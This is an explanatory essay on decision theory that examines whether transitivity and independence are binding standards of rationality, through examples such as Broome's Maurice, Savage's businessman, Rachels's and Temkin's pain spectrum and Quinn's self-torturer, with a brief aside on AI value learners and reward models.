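# Are transitivity and independence binding standards for judging choices?

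## The expected-utility axioms and what it means to judge choices by them

Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of rational choice when outcomes are uncertain. It says that a rational person ranks options by their expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The theory rests on a few axioms, which are conditions on preferences. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether these axioms are binding, meaning that every rational agent must satisfy them, whatever the agent values. Much of the dispute concerns transitivity, which rules out preferences that run in a circle, and independence, which limits how a preference between two possible results of a gamble may depend on the gamble's other possible results.

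Lara Buchak's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* retells the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, a traveller whose preferences run in a circle. He prefers sightseeing in Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to sightseeing in Rome because Rome bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he does not want to be a coward.

Suppose Maurice asks a friend to book his holiday and tells her all this. Whichever of the three she books, he prefers one of the others. He has a reason for each preference, and she can understand all of them. Buchak thinks that, without further argument, it is unclear whether anything is wrong with his preferences. Whether the friend should conclude that he has made a mistake and try to talk him out of one of them depends on what transitivity requires and why anyone should care about meeting that requirement.

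### The four axioms

A ≽ B means that a person considers A at least as preferable as B. The person strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and is indifferent between them (A ∼ B) if both hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains a person's choices. On the "revealed preference" view, popular among economists, preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose.

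A lottery, or gamble, is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. The lottery {p A, (1 − p) B} yields A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B may themselves be lotteries. A utility function u assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes.

The first axiom, completeness, requires some verdict on every pair of options:

A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both).

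Someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana satisfies completeness, because indifference ranks the two equally, but someone who cannot compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty does not. Completeness holds automatically if preference is just choice, because the person has to choose something. It looks much less secure if preference is judgement, and many philosophers deny that rationality requires a view on everything. A common weaker requirement is that a person could fill the gaps in their preferences without breaking the other axioms.

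Transitivity is the condition that Maurice breaks:

If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Transitivity requires that a person who likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, also likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam. Maurice likes home at least as much as Rome, and Rome at least as much as mountaineering, so he would have to like home at least as much as mountaineering. He strictly prefers mountaineering, so his preferences form a cycle and violate transitivity. "Violation" here means only that a set of preferences or choices breaks an axiom, and leaves open whether that is irrational. Some authors see little doubt that violating transitivity is irrational. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), a paper on when a reward signal can express the goals of an AI system, comments on transitivity in a single sentence,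 to the effect that no coherent goal can be cyclical.

Continuity requires a break-even point:

If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then B ∼ {p A, (1 − p) C} for some p from 0 to 1.

If a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, the continuity axiom requires that some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam be as good for them as Bangkok for certain. The axiom fails if an outcome is so bad that no chance of it, however small, is acceptable. Many people think they would never risk death for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which carries a small risk of death.

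The last axiom, independence, concerns mixtures. A preference between two lotteries does not change when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third:

A ≽ B if and only if {p A, (1 − p) C} ≽ {p B, (1 − p) C}, for any C and any p above 0.

Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. The first yields an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and the second yields a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Under independence, someone who prefers apples to bananas must prefer to flip the first coin, whatever the chance of heads and whatever they think of chocolate.

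John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the central theorem of expected-utility theory in 1944 without stating the independence condition. In *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, Fishburn and Wakker show that they had assumed a form of it implicitly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern mixed whole classes of equally preferred lotteries, where later writers mixed single lotteries. Mixing classes makes sense only if replacing a lottery with an equally preferred one leaves the mixture equally preferred, which is a form of independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared this step to adding masses, where the total does not change when one object is replaced by another of the same mass. Fishburn and Wakker point out that experiments have established this for masses, whereas research on risk has shown that people's preferences often violate the matching condition. Jacob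 Marschak and John Nash were the first to state independence in print, in 1950, and Edmond Malinvaud cleared up the confusion about its absence from the 1944 axioms two years later.

Leonard Savage then adapted the idea to choices in which nobody supplies the probabilities. In his framework an option assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and an event is a set of such states. His counterpart of independence is the sure-thing principle: events in which two options give the same result should not affect the choice between them. With the fruit again, and the weather in place of the coin:

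| Option | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| f | apple | chocolate |
| g | banana | chocolate |
| f′ | apple | nothing |
| g′ | banana | nothing |

Options f and g differ only if it rains, and so do f′ and g′, in exactly the same way. By the sure-thing principle, anyone who weakly prefers f to g must also weakly prefer f′ to g′. Fishburn and Wakker show that the principle and independence are equivalent when the probabilities are known, though the proof is less elementary than people sometimes thought. When the probabilities are unknown, the principle yields expected utility only under further conditions.

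### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Suppose a lottery L yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, outcome x₂ with probability p₂, and so on. Its expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries L and M, L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). The proof assumes that any mixture of two lotteries is also a lottery, and that a lottery over lotteries is the same as a simple lottery with the same overall probabilities.

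*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker who thinks rain has probability 0.6 and must decide whether to take an umbrella. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and being dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

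Now suppose the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8. The order of the outcomes is the same as before, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice. Expected utility therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. Preferences over lotteries determine these relative sizes. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4.

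The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 instead, Bangkok gets 4, and the numbers represent the same preferences. In general, multiplying every utility by a positive constant and then adding the same constant to each changes no comparison of expected utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to converting Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. Because only the scale and zero point are arbitrary, it is meaningful to say that Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, but not that Cardiff is worth twice as much as some other city. The numbers also don't measure whether one person values a city more than another person does. Two travellers can have identical preferences over these cities and all lotteries among them, even if one would love to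 go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least.

The theorem establishes that a person's preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when they can be represented as maximising expected utility. It does not establish that anyone ought to have such preferences, so a person who rejects independence can still accept the proof. As Buchak notes, the theorem lets the debate focus on the axioms, which are easier to assess one at a time than a formula is. People can satisfy all four axioms without ever calculating an expected utility. The theorem also leaves open whether utility is something real in the mind, such as strength of desire, or just a convenient summary of preferences.

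No utility function fits Maurice's preferences, because it would have to assign mountaineering a higher number than home, home a higher number than Rome, and Rome a higher number than mountaineering. This makes the instruction "maximise expected utility" ambiguous in his case, and Buchak distinguishes two readings. The first, "given your utility function, maximise its expectation", helps Maurice only if he has a utility function that these preferences fail to reflect. The second, "be such that there is a utility function whose expectation you maximise", is equivalent to obeying the axioms. It requires Maurice to give up at least one of his three preferences but doesn't specify which.

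### Describing, judging and interpreting

People put the axioms to three different uses, and Maurice's cycle counts for something different in each.

Psychologists and economists use the axioms to describe behaviour, asking whether people's choices fit expected utility. The theory makes faulty predictions in many real situations, and researchers who want accurate descriptions have largely moved to other models, such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, in which a person who expects $2000 treats anything less as a loss. These researchers count Maurice as further evidence against the old model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that faulty predictions do not settle how people should choose.

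To judge choices by the axioms is to treat them as a standard that a person can fail to meet. José Luis Bermúdez, whose book is discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Decision Theory and Rationality*, further divides this use into guiding one's own action and assessing an agent's choices. Either way, a violation counts against the person only if the axiom is binding. Supporters have to argue that it is, whether from the meaning of "better", from what it takes to pursue one's ends, or from money pumps (series of offers through which an agent, following its preferences, pays for something it could have had for free). An opponent can instead treat Maurice's case as evidence against transitivity.

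The third use is interpretation. In 1926 Frank Ramsey showed how to infer what people believe and value from their preferences, assuming those preferences obey certain axioms. His axioms differed from Savage's but lead to roughly the same result. Since real people do not obey such axioms perfectly, Buchak proposes that the interpreter find the closest set of preferences that does, and infer the person's beliefs and desires from that set. For example, if a woman gets up at seven to run on most days but occasionally sleeps through her alarm, the interpreter would conclude that she prefers to exercise in the morning, and would not treat the lapses as evidence of a second, conflicting desire.

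This works for the runner because her lapses are few and her choices on other mornings all fit the same preference. Maurice's case is harder because reversing any one of his three preferences removes the cycle, and each reversal leaves a different holiday ranked first. If "closest" means changing as little as possible, the three reversals tie. Buchak allows other measures of closeness, such as keeping the values the person would endorse when thinking clearly. But to apply that measure, Maurice's friend has to decide which of his reasons he would still endorse when thinking clearly, and that goes beyond interpreting him. Buchak also concedes that the method, as it stands, can find that someone's preferences sometimes fail to match their desires, but not that the desires themselves are inconsistent.

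A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their choices or judgements and acts or advises accordingly. It is in much the same position as Maurice's friend, except that its designers decide in advance how it will treat a violation. Many such systems use a reward model, a learned function that gives each option one score, so they cannot represent cyclical preferences. Bowling and colleagues consider a learning agent that pursues another party's preferences. They prove that a reward based only on the agent's latest experience can express a goal if and only if the underlying preferences satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, about how adding an earlier event to two histories scales the preference between them. Cyclical preferences violate transitivity, so no reward of this kind can express them for the agent to learn.

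### Preference and betterness

The discussion so far has been about what a person prefers. The word "transitivity" is also used in a parallel dispute about what is better, morally or all things considered. The transitivity of "better than" is the claim that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C, whatever anyone prefers.

Larry Temkin denies that "better than" must be transitive. Transitivity could fail if the relevant consideration changes from pair to pair. Suppose speed matters most in comparing cars A and B, and B is no slower; safety matters most in comparing B and C, and C is no less safe; and beauty matters most in comparing A and C. Then C need not be at least as good as A. Broome answers that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than". He argues that the desirability of a fully specified option cannot change merely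 because it is compared with a different option. He also interprets utility as a measure of betterness, and suggests that one thing is better than another if and only if a rational person would prefer it.

If Broome is right about that last link, settling one dispute settles the other. Without the link, someone can hold that betterness is transitive and still not fault Maurice's preferences, on the ground that a taste in holidays is not a judgment about what is best. And if Temkin is right that betterness can be cyclical, a person who judged every comparison correctly would have cyclical preferences, and an adviser who made them transitive would introduce an error.

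## The case that every rational agent must satisfy the axioms

The best-known defence of the axioms is that people who violate them can lose money through a series of trades. Other defences involve no trades, and the most ambitious of these is that denying transitivity is a mistake in logic.

### Transitivity and the logic of comparatives

Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, writes "Fer than" for the comparative of any adjective F, such as "redder than" or "more impressive than". He states two principles:

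Asymmetry: if x is Fer than y, then y is not Fer than x.

Transitivity: whenever x is Fer than y, and y in turn is Fer than z, x is also Fer than z.

Broome takes the transitivity and asymmetry of "better than" to be principles of logic. If he is right, someone who says that home is better than Rome, Rome is better than mountaineering, and mountaineering is better than home has contradicted himself. By transitivity, the first two claims imply that home is better than mountaineering, and asymmetry then rules out the third.

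Transitivity applies only where x is Fer (more F) than y and y is Fer than z, so it can hold even though many things are hard to rank. Broome, for example, thinks there is no determinate answer to whether Salisbury Cathedral or Stonehenge is more impressive.

How we describe hard cases matters, as one of Broome's examples shows. A person is choosing between an adventurous career and a secure one whose income can vary. Suppose she cannot say which is better if the secure job pays $40,000, and still cannot say if it pays $41,000. If she calls the careers equally good in both cases, she contradicts herself. The secure job is better at the higher salary, and anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other, which Broome counts as a further principle of logic. He would say that the careers were never equally good, and that the comparison is indeterminate. This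 saves transitivity but doesn't support completeness, which requires every pair of options to be comparable. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, felt some temptation to allow options that a person cannot compare, but guessed that this would prove a blind alley.

Broome states his principles without deriving them from anything more basic. One reason to accept them is that "better" seems to mean "having more goodness", much as "heavier" means "having more weight", and amounts of a single quantity cannot run in a circle. Temkin's side denies that goodness is such a quantity. Broome's reply to the example of the three cars was that an option's desirability does not change with what it is compared to. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, argues that stable values are not enough. Transitivity can fail even if values never change, provided they have several dimensions that do not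 simply add up. Three flats, scored from 1 to 3 on each dimension, illustrate the possibility:

| Flat | Space | Light | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose one flat is better than another if it scores higher on at least two dimensions. Flat A then comes out better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, though no score has changed. Broome can answer that scoring higher on most dimensions is not the same as being better, and most people would probably want to know how large the differences are before agreeing that C is better than A. Still, the example shows that Broome must assume not only that values are stable but also that each flat has an overall amount of goodness, which his opponents dispute.

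### From betterness to preference

Even if Broome is right about comparatives, his argument applies to preferences only with an extra premise, because "prefers" is a verb, and verbs that relate two things can run in a circle. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, transitivity is non-negotiable if rational preference is a judgement of betterness or desirability. On that view, Maurice holds three beliefs that cannot all be true. An economist who identifies preference with choice can't use this argument, because someone who chooses home over Rome isn't asserting anything that a later choice could contradict.

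Maurice cannot escape Broome's argument by saying that his preferences are only about what suits him, because "suits him better than" is itself a comparative. A better reply is that his three preferences express different comparatives. Home is less boring than Rome, Rome is less frightening than mountaineering, and mountaineering is braver than staying at home. Each of these comparatives is transitive, and the three statements are consistent. Broome's argument applies to Maurice only once he judges which holiday is better overall. The claim that he must make this judgement to choose well is plausible, but it is a claim about practical reasoning and does not follow from the logic of comparatives.

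According to *Making Non-Transitive Betterness Behave* (2018), many philosophers and economists start from the plausible claim that "is rationally preferred to" is transitive, and infer that "better than" must be transitive too. Some who think betterness is not transitive use the same link between betterness and rational preference to conclude that rational preference is not transitive either. The link by itself therefore doesn't support transitivity.

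### Why a cycle is a problem for the person who has it

Savage's own defence of transitivity is more modest. He wants his axioms mainly to check his own decisions for consistency, and admits that he cannot say much about why consistency is desirable. He does not see how he could refute a critic who rarely makes mistakes in logic but flouts the axioms as a matter of personal taste. He can only report that noticing a cycle in his own preferences makes him uncomfortable, much as noticing a contradiction among his beliefs does. When he compares the three preferences in such a cycle, he finds that he no longer holds at least one of them.

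This is a good reason for Savage, and anyone who reacts as he does, to avoid cycles. It doesn't show that Maurice should do the same if he considers all three of his preferences and still holds them.

One argument does not depend on how Maurice feels. Suppose all three holidays are on offer and he must pick one. Whichever he picks, he prefers one of the other two. If it is irrational to take an option while preferring an available alternative, he has no rational choice. This problem arises in a single choice, without anyone exploiting him. A person with complete and transitive preferences never has it when choosing from a finite list, since they like at least one option at least as much as each of the others.

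The restriction to finite lists matters because, with infinitely many options, even someone with transitive preferences can lack an undefeated option. If she can have any number of extra healthy days she names, and she always prefers more, then every number she could name is worse than a larger one. So lacking an undefeated option does not by itself prove that someone's preferences are defective. A defender can reply that the unlimited offer causes the trouble here, while an offer of three holidays is ordinary.

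The argument also counts only against strict cycles, while transitivity rules out other patterns too. Someone might be indifferent between coffee with no sugar and coffee with a few grains, and between a few grains and a few more, but prefer no sugar to the largest amount. Her preferences violate transitivity, which requires that, given the two indifferences, she like the sweetest cup at least as much as the plain one. Yet she can take the plain cup, and there is nothing she prefers to it, so the argument does not apply to her.

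Maurice could also reply that his preferences hold when he has two holidays to choose from, and that with three on offer he has a further preference for, say, staying at home. Then he does have a rational choice from the three. But he must explain why he would choose home over both Rome and mountaineering when he would refuse home if mountaineering were the only alternative. He may have an explanation, but someone who thinks the comparison between two options depends only on those two options will not accept it.

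### Savage's businessman

The case for independence starts from a different kind of example. A businessman is considering whether to buy some property, and thinks the next presidential election matters to the decision. He concludes that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. So he decides to buy without waiting for the result. Savage thinks no other principle of decision beyond logic itself is accepted as readily as the one behind this reasoning, except perhaps the assumption that preferences form an ordering.

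Savage doesn't use the businessman's principle as an axiom, because it mentions what a person knows, and his formal framework has no term for knowledge. He moves from the example to the formal sure-thing principle in three steps:

1. If the businessman knew that an event B had occurred, his preference between two options would not depend on what they yield when B does not occur.
2. We can therefore change what the options yield outside B so that they agree there. The two options are then equivalent if B does not occur.
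3. The preference between these altered options should match the preference he would have if he knew B. It should not matter which common results we wrote in.

The example is very persuasive, but some of its force comes from a weaker principle. If the election alone settles what he will gain or lose, buying leaves him better off whoever wins, so even someone who rejects independence can agree that he should buy. Savage's principle also applies when some risk remains after the election, perhaps because the property's value will still depend on interest rates. In that case the businessman ranks the gambles that would remain after each result, and the principle requires his overall preference to follow those rankings. Someone who cares about the spread of outcomes across the whole gamble can accept the weaker principle and reject Savage's.

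The informal principle also needs a restriction that is not apparent from Savage's example, which is that the choice must not affect the probability of the event. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, retells a variant by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in which the election is for mayor and buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. The businessman thinks the Democrat would be a disaster for the city. Suppose buying is worth 1 to him whoever wins, a Democratic victory is worth −10 to him, and buying raises its probability from 0.3 to 0.6. Not buying has an expected utility of 0.3 × (−10) = −3, and buying has 1 + 0.6 × (−10) = −5. He should therefore not buy before the election, though he would be glad to buy after either result.

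Jeffrey responded by limiting the principle to cases where the states are independent of the acts. Pearl thinks this excludes too many cases, and requires only that the choice not causally affect the probability of the event. Either restriction handles the mayor example without weakening the case for independence between lotteries, where the probabilities of the mixture are fixed in advance.

### Samuelson on outcomes that exclude each other

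The economist Paul Samuelson (1952), in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom*, tried to explain why independence should hold for gambles when a similar condition clearly fails for ordinary goods. A person's preference between a left shoe and a glove may well depend on whether she also has a right shoe, because the two shoes are complements, each worth more with the other. In such cases, her preference between two bundles depends on what the bundles have in common. Fishburn and Wakker show that the condition ruling this out for bundles has the same mathematical form as the sure-thing principle, so the mathematics cannot explain why one condition is plausible and the other is not.

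Samuelson's explanation is that a person gets everything in a bundle but only one outcome of a lottery. Savage first persuaded him to accept independence with an argument about betting, but Samuelson later found the exclusiveness of the outcomes more convincing. He wrote that "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive' convinced me". Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already remarked that mutually exclusive alternatives cannot be complements.

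The HET Website's *The Early Debates* illustrates the point with two travel agencies. One offers a chance of a ticket to Paris, the other the same chance of a ticket to London, and both give customers who miss out vouchers for London theatres. Nobody can receive both the vouchers and the London ticket, so although the vouchers would be useful in London, they give a customer who prefers Paris no reason to choose the London agency.

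This is a strong argument against one way of violating independence. Anyone who chose the London agency because of the vouchers would have misunderstood the offer. But the argument does not cover someone who understands the offer and cares about a feature of the gamble as a whole. Suppose a cautious person values a gamble at the average of its expected payoff and its worst payoff:

| Gamble | Expected payoff | Worst payoff | Value |
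|---|---|---|---|
| A: $50 for certain | $50 | $50 | 50 |
| B: 1/2 chance of $120, otherwise nothing | $60 | $0 | 30 |
| A′: 1/2 chance of A, otherwise nothing | $25 | $0 | 12.5 |
| B′: 1/2 chance of B, otherwise nothing | $30 | $0 | 15 |

She prefers A to B and B′ to A′, so she violates independence. She knows she can't receive both $50 and nothing. She likes A because it guarantees her something, and A′ doesn't. The choices that the economist Maurice Allais used against independence also depend on the appeal of a guarantee.

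Samuelson's argument rules out her preferences only if the value of a gamble comes from its outcomes taken one at a time. His defenders have reasons to think it does. She will get only one outcome, and once she has it, the spread of the others will make no difference to her. Also, if the first stage of A′ or B′ goes well, she will face a choice between A and B, and she considers A better. Hammond and *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* develop arguments from sequences of choices like this. But she has to choose before she knows which outcome she will get, so she is choosing the whole gamble. The fact that only one outcome will occur doesn't give her a reason to ignore the gamble's worst case. On this point Samuelson assumes much of what he is supposed to prove.

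### Harsanyi on serious decisions

The economist John Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, called the axioms "absolutely inescapable criteria of rationality for policy decisions". He conceded that some of the axioms others had used were questionable. But he thought that expected utility needs little beyond the basic axioms of probability, the sure-thing principle and a postulate of probabilistic equivalence, which requires indifference between lotteries that offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. Peter Hammond notes that Harsanyi consistently upheld this standard in ethics and social choice, despite frequent criticism.

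Harsanyi's position is easier to defend because he restricts it to serious policy decisions. A gambler may enjoy the suspense of a long shot, and so have reason to care about more than the prizes, but a minister deciding how high to build a flood barrier shouldn't choose an option for its excitement. The minister may, however, want to secure a tolerable result for the town even if this lowers the expected benefit. Such caution about the worst case is different from a taste for excitement, and it seems especially reasonable in flood protection. Harsanyi would need to show that this caution is also a mistake, which calling the sure-thing principle compelling does not do.

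### Whether the axioms leave people free to choose their ends

Defenders often say that the axioms are binding because they require so little. They restrict how a person's preferences fit together but leave her free to choose her ends. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nothing in expected utility theory requires selfishness. A person can prefer giving money to charity over spending it on lavish dinners, or prefer to die rather than let her child die. If the axioms required particular ends, anyone with different ends could reasonably reject them.

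The axioms also allow a good deal of caution about money. In an example that goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, a lottery ticket costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man may sensibly buy it. Suppose a poorer man has only 9,000 ducats, and his utility is 0 for having nothing, 0.6 for having 9,000 ducats and 1 for having 20,000. Keeping his money has a utility of 0.6 and buying the ticket has an expected utility of 0.5, so he should refuse. The axioms allow this because they don't require him to value the second 9,000 ducats as much as the first.

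This freedom concerns the value of outcomes. The cautious person in the table above has ordinary views about outcomes, since she prefers more money to less. Yet her two preferences together violate independence, because no assignment of utilities to the dollar amounts can produce both. A defender of the axioms will say that money is her end and the rule is a bad way to pursue it. She can reply that having a guarantee is also one of her ends. The axioms are neutral between ends only if all ends are outcomes, which she disputes.

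The same problem arises for fairness. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, and an official is indifferent about which of them receives it. Independence requires the official to remain indifferent when each outcome is replaced by a 50-50 chance of that outcome or Ann receiving the kidney. Bob's outcome then becomes a coin toss between the patients, while Ann's still gives her the kidney for certain. So the official cannot prefer the coin toss without violating independence, even though many people would think it fairer. Defenders of independence can reply that receiving the kidney after a fair toss is a different outcome from receiving it without one, which makes the preference permissible. This reply depends on when two outcomes count as different, and Broome has his own account of that. If defenders refuse to draw the distinction, the official has to give up either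 independence or a moral view that seems reasonable.

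## Spectrum arguments against transitivity

Maurice's cycle depends on his own fears and dislikes, so he may just be confused about what he wants. The best-known argument against the transitivity of "better than" instead uses comparisons on which most people agree. The philosopher Stuart Rachels devised it in 1993, after reading an earlier article by Temkin. Temkin published a version in 1996, before Rachels (1998) published his own.

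In what Temkin calls a spectrum argument, small and plausible comparisons along a series conflict with a plausible comparison of its two ends if "better than" is transitive.

### A series of pains

In *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, Carlson quotes Rachels's series, which begins with one year of excruciating agony. The second outcome is 100 years of slightly milder pain, the third is 10,000 years of pain slightly milder than that, and the twenty-sixth and last is 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, Nebel (2018) only doubles the duration each time, and his series ends with about 34 million years of something like a hangnail.

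The argument has three parts:

1. Each outcome is worse than the one before it, because the pain is only slightly milder and lasts much longer.
2. If "better than" is transitive, so is "worse than". The third outcome is worse than the second and the second is worse than the first, so the third is worse than the first. The fourth is worse than the third, so it is also worse than the first. Repeating this shows that the last outcome is worse than the first.
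3. The last outcome is not worse than the first. A year of agony is worse than a hangnail, however long the hangnail lasts.

The second and third parts contradict each other. Anyone who wants to avoid the contradiction has to give up one of the step claims, the claim about the two ends, or transitivity.

The drops in intensity must not shrink as the series goes on. If the intensities were 100, 75, 62.5 and so on, with each step halving the distance to 50, the series would never reach a mild pain. In *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, Pummer (2017) therefore assumes a finite list of intensities from torture to a hangnail, with barely perceptible differences between neighbours.

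In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) asks whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain or a slightly milder one for two, three or five times as long. He then describes two very long lives. One contains fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of torture, which the victim afterwards forgets, and the other contains sixteen bites a month and no torture. At a lecture to about forty people, everyone preferred the shorter pain, and all but one preferred the life without torture. Temkin estimates that over 95% of the thousands of people he has asked give the same answers. This estimate from lecture audiences is informal, but it suggests that the two intuitions are common.

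Horta (2014) points out in *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View* that the mosquito bites are intermittent, while the torture is close to continuous, and that many people think a pain is less bad if it comes in short, widely spaced episodes. The last pain in the example should therefore be mild but uninterrupted, as it is in Rachels's series.

The argument also does not need absurdly long lives, because the number of sufferers can increase instead of the duration. In a review of Temkin's *Rethinking the Good*, Kraut describes a series that begins with ten people who are severely depressed six days a week. The next group is fifty people who are slightly less depressed, five days a week. Each later group is larger and its depression milder, until an enormous number of people feel "pretty down" once a month.

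### A transitive ranking of the series

A formula shows what someone who keeps transitivity has to give up. Let the badness of a pain with intensity i that lasts d years be

i² × d/(d + 1).

If a pain of intensity i and duration d has badness i² × d/(d + 1), its badness increases with duration but always stays below i², because d/(d + 1) never reaches 1. The sequence starts with one year of pain at intensity 100, and each step lowers the intensity by 1 and doubles the duration.

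| Steps taken | Intensity | Years | Badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 99 | 2 | 6,534 |
| 2 | 98 | 4 | 7,683 |
| 3 | 97 | 8 | 8,364 |
| 4 | 96 | 16 | 8,674 |
| 5 | 95 | 32 | 8,752 |
| 6 | 94 | 64 | 8,700 |
| 7 | 93 | 128 | 8,582 |
| 30 | 70 | about 1.07 billion | 4,900 |
| 99 | 1 | 2⁹⁹ | 1 |

The ranking is transitive because it assigns each pain a single number. It also matches the intuition about the two ends, since the year of agony scores 5,000 and the mild pain scores about 1. But under this ranking, only the first five steps lead to something worse. At the sixth step, badness falls from about 8,752 to 8,700, and it keeps falling for the rest of the series.

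Doubling the duration might be too small an increase at the sixth step. On this formula, 104 years at intensity 94 would be worse than 32 years at 95. But at the seventh step no increase is large enough. A pain of intensity 93 scores less than 93², or 8,649, however long it lasts, while 64 years at intensity 94 score 8,700. So someone who accepts the formula has to say that 64 years at intensity 94 are worse than even a trillion years at 93.

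Pummer calls this kind of view Limited Sensitivity to Duration. He finds it very implausible because he thinks that making a pain vastly longer makes it vastly worse, however long it already is. The table contains an even harder case, in which the formula ranks a year at intensity 100 as worse than a billion years at intensity 70.

Someone who finds this unacceptable can multiply intensity by duration instead. Then every step makes things worse except the last, where the scores tie. But the mild pain at the end scores 2⁹⁹ and the year of agony only 100, so the mild pain counts as worse. Each formula therefore keeps transitivity by contradicting something most of Temkin's audiences believe.

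### Temkin's diagnosis

Temkin thinks people use one principle to compare neighbouring pains in the series and another to compare the two ends. They compare neighbouring pains using what he calls the First Standard View, on which a shorter and more intense pain is better than a longer and milder one if the difference in intensity is small enough and the difference in duration large enough. For the two ends, they use the Second Standard View, on which an intense pain that seriously damages a person's life is worse than a mild pain that hardly affects it, almost regardless of how long the mild pain lasts.

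Whether this can be right depends on what goodness is like. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on what that outcome contains. Each outcome therefore has a degree of goodness, which Temkin suggests we think of as a number. One outcome is better than another if its number is higher, and since "higher than" is transitive for numbers, so is "better than" for outcomes. Both formulas above fit this view.

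On the Essentially Comparative View, which factors matter and how much they matter can depend on what an outcome is compared with, as in the example of the three cars. Duration might determine which of two neighbouring pains is worse but hardly matter in a comparison between the pains at the two ends of the spectrum.

Under a crude "five-point rule", the longer of two pains is worse if their intensities differ by at most five points; otherwise, the more intense one is worse. In the table's series, this rule ranks each pain as worse than the one before it, but also ranks the year at intensity 100 as worse than 2⁹⁹ years at intensity 1, so its rankings form a cycle.

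The rule also raises a question about Temkin's diagnosis, because neither the rule nor the intensities and durations it applies to change from one comparison to the next. The same was true of the three flats. Muñoz suggests that a fixed rule applied to fixed features explains all alleged failures of transitivity better than values that change with the comparison. If he is right, an opponent of transitivity does not need to claim that a year of agony becomes less bad when we compare it with something else.

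Temkin grants that Broome may use "better than" for a relation that is transitive by definition. He is interested in another sense, in which A is better than B if there is most reason, from an impartial point of view, to rank A as more desirable. The meaning of a word cannot settle whether that relation is transitive, because that depends on what reasons there are. This seems a fair reply to the argument from the logic of comparatives, but it does not show that the relation is not transitive.

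For years Temkin argued that spectrum arguments show that transitivity fails, but he now considers this too strong. He thinks they show that we cannot keep transitivity and both Standard Views. He compares himself to a juggler who has to drop one of several fragile balls but cannot bear to lose any of them.

### The self-torturer

The series of pains is about which outcomes are better. Warren Quinn gave a version about one person's preferences in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, first published in 1990. A man agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may try out the settings before returning to his current one. He then either stays there or moves up one setting in exchange for $10,000. He can never permanently move down.

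At every setting he prefers to move up, since he gains $10,000 and feels no difference. But the highest settings are excruciating, and he would rather be at 0 with nothing than at 1,000 with $10 million. His preferences therefore form a cycle over 1,001 settings. White (2017) gives an everyday parallel. Eating one doughnut on any given day brings a definite pleasure and negligible harm, but eating one every day for a long time may do more harm than the pleasures are worth.

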